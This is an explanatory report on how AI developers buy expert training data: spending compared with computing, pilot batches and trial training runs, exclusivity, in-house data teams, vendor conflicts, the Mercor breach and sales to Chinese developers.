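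The chief executive of Labelbox has said that each leading developer now spends more than $1 billion a year on data. Labelbox sells data, so it has an interest in making that claim, but Mercor's revenue makes the figure plausible. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A data budget of $1 billion would be 2% of that, and $5 billion would be 10%.

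Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, but this widely repeated figure is a secondhand estimate. Two data entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, and that AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. If the $500 million figure is right, most of it must have gone to other vendors.

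The six developers spend an average of $83 million each on data, which is more than half of what MiniMax spends on research computing in a year. Data may therefore take a larger share of the budget at a small developer than at OpenAI. But large companies such as Tencent and ByteDance probably account for much of the six developers' total, which also excludes purchases from Chinese vendors.

The answer depends heavily on which costs go into the comparison:

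| Data | Computing | Data cost divided by computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of leading models | 3.1 |
| Vendors' revenue, 2024 | All research computing, using the shares from Denain and Wu | 0.3–0.7 |
| M1's items at an assumed $100 each | M1's reinforcement learning | 28 |
| M1's items at an assumed $100 each | MiniMax's research computing for a year | 0.1 |
| Mercor's sales to all model developers, first half of 2026 | Anthropic's computing in the third quarter, including customers' use | 0.06 |

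Human data can be the largest cost of one round of post-training, but a leading developer spends far more on computing overall. Neither comparison shows whether a dollar spent on human data improves a model more than a dollar spent on computing. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could almost certainly have afforded more human data. It may have expected too little benefit from buying more, or not found enough data worth buying.

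### From a weakness to an order

Developers usually buy data to improve something their model does badly, starting with work of high economic value. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved through fields such as finance, law, cybersecurity and science, roughly in that order. Some buyers prepare detailed requests. Tencent had one ready covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI when American vendors came to meet customers, according to Roko's Basilisk.

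Suppose a developer finds that its model writes poor memos on construction disputes. The developer should read the failed attempts before it buys expert data. If the model applies the wrong rule on penalties or misses the decisive email, tasks written by a lawyer may help. If it fails because it can't open the spreadsheet of accounts, the developer needs an engineer to fix the software.

#### The pilot batch

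The developer might then order 200 tasks instead of 10,000. Its own staff or an outside lawyer can read much of a batch that small, solve some of the tasks and check whether an answer can get a passing grade without doing the work. This catches wrong answer keys and carelessly written rubrics, but it can't show whether training on the tasks improves the model.

For that the developer needs a trial training run, and it has to compare the result with the right alternative. Suppose the model passes 30% of a private test of construction memos. After some extra training on tasks the developer already owns, it passes 34%. After the same amount of training with the 200 new tasks mixed in, it passes 39%. The new tasks deserve credit for five points, because the model would have gained the other four anyway. (These scores are invented.)

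Vendors' own results often don't compare expert-made tasks with cheaper ones. EconoTimes describes a guide in which Mercor reports training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks that specialists prepared. On 480 separate tasks, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. This large gain is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show how much the model would have gained from cheaper tasks with the same amount of computing.

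The number of test tasks also matters. With one attempt at each of 480 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.6 points, so a gain of 11 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the same gain could easily be luck. To measure a gain of five points reliably, a developer would need more than 480 tasks or several attempts at each.

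#### From 200 tasks to 10,000

The 200 pilot tasks cost $1,050 each, or $210,000 in total, which is $42,000 for each of the five points gained. A larger order will add far fewer points per dollar, and the developer can estimate how many by also training on parts of the batch. Suppose 50 tasks add 2.4 points, 100 add 3.7 and all 200 add 5.0, so each doubling adds 1.3 points. Going from 200 tasks to 10,000 takes 5.6 doublings, which would add about 7 points for $10.3 million. That is $1.4 million per point, more than 30 times the pilot's cost per point.

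This is a long way to extrapolate from three measurements, so a cautious buyer would order 1,000 tasks next and measure again. At $278 of computing per task, as in Foody's example, the two main training runs in these trials would cost about $111,000, which is over half the price of the pilot tasks but only 1% of the price of the full order.

A successful pilot also doesn't guarantee that the full order will be good. A vendor has an incentive to put its best lawyers on the first 200 tasks, and may have to hire lawyers it hasn't worked with before for the next 9,800. The developer should keep sampling deliveries and, for a large order, repeat the pilot partway through.

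If the data works, the developer has to decide whether to pay for exclusive rights to it. A Mercor vice president told 硅星人Pro that Mercor designs some data sets with a developer for its use alone and sells others to several buyers, who share the cost. Exclusive rights can make tasks four to five times as expensive, so keeping a $10.5 million order exclusive might cost at least another $31.5 million. The rights also cover only what the vendor delivers. A lawyer who wrote a set of documents for one developer can still write a similar set for another, and EconoTimes notes that vendors may adapt or reuse environments.

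A shared data set may also save a smaller developer time, presumably because others have already found out what the data is good for. Forbes reported that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese developers spend testing different ways to train.

If the data doesn't work, the developer stops ordering, and the people who make it may never learn why the orders stopped. Katya, the writer in 科技迷M's report, joined her first project shortly before it was cancelled, when several hundred people were writing questions, answers and criteria for it. She couldn't have told whether the cause was a failed trial, a change of plan or a budget cut. New work can start just as abruptly. She received her next job offer on a Sunday and was to sign the contract 45 minutes before a training session at 6:30 that evening.

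### Stricter buyers in late 2026

Data buyers did not always run such trials. 硅星人Pro reported that by November 2026 Chinese developers had begun to calculate the return on their purchases, and that some had blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. The article also includes unconfirmed accounts of companies buying test questions to climb public rankings, and of experts putting their names on machine-written data.

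A trial run protects a buyer from only some of this. It would expose tasks that taught the developer's model nothing, but tasks that a model wrote and a lawyer merely signed would still pass if they worked. The developer would then have paid a lawyer's price for something it could have generated for about a dollar.

Measuring returns also favours data that quickly improves scores on existing tests. A task that teaches a model to notice when a client has asked the wrong question could be very valuable, but a test that scores only the answer to the stated question would not measure that benefit. A developer that buys strictly by measured gains therefore needs to keep improving its tests.

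The stricter checks don't seem to have reduced overall spending. According to the same article, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their outside purchases in 2026. Mercor estimates that leading developers have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but it sells such data and so has an interest in showing that demand is high. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that customers have reduced their spending from time to time, and that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets for one year. There are no published figures on how many suppliers lost business in the latest round.

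### Making data or buying it

A developer that distrusts vendors can make the data itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in *ai-industry · 2026-05-08 · Tier 2* (2026), said in May that much of the data sold to Chinese developers was relatively poor, so they were often better off building data and environments in-house. Researchers at these developers spend a meaningful part of their time on this work.

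DeepSeek may have gone furthest in involving researchers in data work. People familiar with the company told 硅星人Pro that 90% of its researchers work on data in some way, and the article says research groups help label data while they wait for chips. That is a sensible use of idle time, but it is expensive if it takes people away from research. Researchers know where the model fails, but they usually know very little about contract terms such as penalty clauses.

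Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys data. DeepSeek has created a position for data purchasing, and MiniMax has only recently begun to organise its buying. ByteDance has merged several purchasing and quality-control teams into one department.

The financial side of the choice depends mostly on volume. If a vendor keeps a third of the price, a developer that spends $30 million a year pays $10 million for recruitment, management and profit. An internal team that did the same work for $6 million would save $4 million. If the developer spends only $9 million, the vendor's share is $3 million and the team would lose money. (The cost of the team is invented.)

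Steady demand also matters. A developer may need 200 construction lawyers in March and 200 radiologists in April, and an internal team would have to recruit each group from scratch. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Few of them will know construction law, but a vendor with many customers has more chances to find work for those who do.

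Some knowledge is hard to get from either source. According to 硅星人Pro, Anthropic places engineers inside client companies, where they map out how the work is done and install its systems. Financial firms are reluctant to give outsiders this access, but some agree because they fear that a competitor will do so first. An engineer there can see which documents a bank's lawyers actually read before they approve a loan, while a contractor can only reconstruct this from memory. Developers that buy most of their tasks still keep the final quality checks in-house.

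### When suppliers serve competitors

When developers buy data, they reveal to the vendor what their model can't do. A rival who learned of an order for 10,000 tasks on construction disputes would have a good idea of the model's weaknesses and of what the next version should do better, even without seeing any of the tasks.

The risk of leaks became a serious concern in 2025, when Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI at a valuation of more than $29 billion and hired its chief executive. Buteau recounts a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale because Meta's competitors feared that their plans and technical knowledge could leak. Many other developers stopped working with Scale, and Mercor clearly benefited, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*.

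The same problem may be developing in China. Alibaba is reportedly leading an investment of about $300 million in UniPat, a data company less than a year old, with Tencent taking part. Other developers that want to buy from UniPat would then have to consider who owns it.

#### The Mercor breach

A vendor can also leak its customers' secrets by accident. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. They used credentials stolen in that attack to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, which many companies use to connect their software to AI models. These versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but the attackers got into Mercor. 硅星人Pro reports that four terabytes leaked and that a class action followed, in addition to Meta's suspension of its projects.

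Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that training data worth billions was now available to China. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats expert data as a main source of America's lead and warns that this advantage is disappearing. Stolen tasks would be more useful than a rival model's answers because they come with the rubrics. The tasks lose value as models learn to pass them, but the information in the files about how the leading developers specify and grade work could stay useful longer. Neither Tan's remark nor the size of the leak shows that another developer trained on the data.

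#### American vendors and Chinese customers

Rivals can also share a vendor without any theft. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors that reportedly serve Chinese developers, American developers and the Pentagon. In November, ChinaTalk linked nine companies to such work, though EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied by company. SemiAnalysis believes Surge's environments played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but no published trial compares those models with and without the environments.

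In December, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied that it was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Micro1 and Scale AI compete with Mercor, which gives their founders a commercial reason to attack it, but that doesn't make the concern baseless. A vendor could keep every file confidential and still apply what it learned on an American project to a Chinese one, because its managers and reviewers would remember what worked.

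Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors that seek US government contracts to give up their Chinese customers. Mercor gets about 2% of its revenue from China, so it would lose little revenue by doing this today. But it appears to want more Chinese customers. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company wants to open an office in Asia in 2027 and win more clients there, including Chinese developers.

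Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers, so it has good reason to look for other customers. If five developers contributed equally to that share, losing one would cut Mercor's revenue by 18%. Mercor expects start-ups and large companies in other industries to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030. The developers would also benefit from this shift, because a vendor that suddenly loses a major customer may dismiss reviewers its other customers depend on.

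A developer can limit how much a single breach exposes by dividing its orders among several vendors, but this makes it more likely to be affected by a breach. If each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others, a developer with three vendors has a 14% chance of being affected by at least one. Each breach would expose only about a third of its orders, and the chance of all of them being exposed in the same year would fall from 5% to about one in 8,000. That protection would disappear if all three vendors used the same compromised software.
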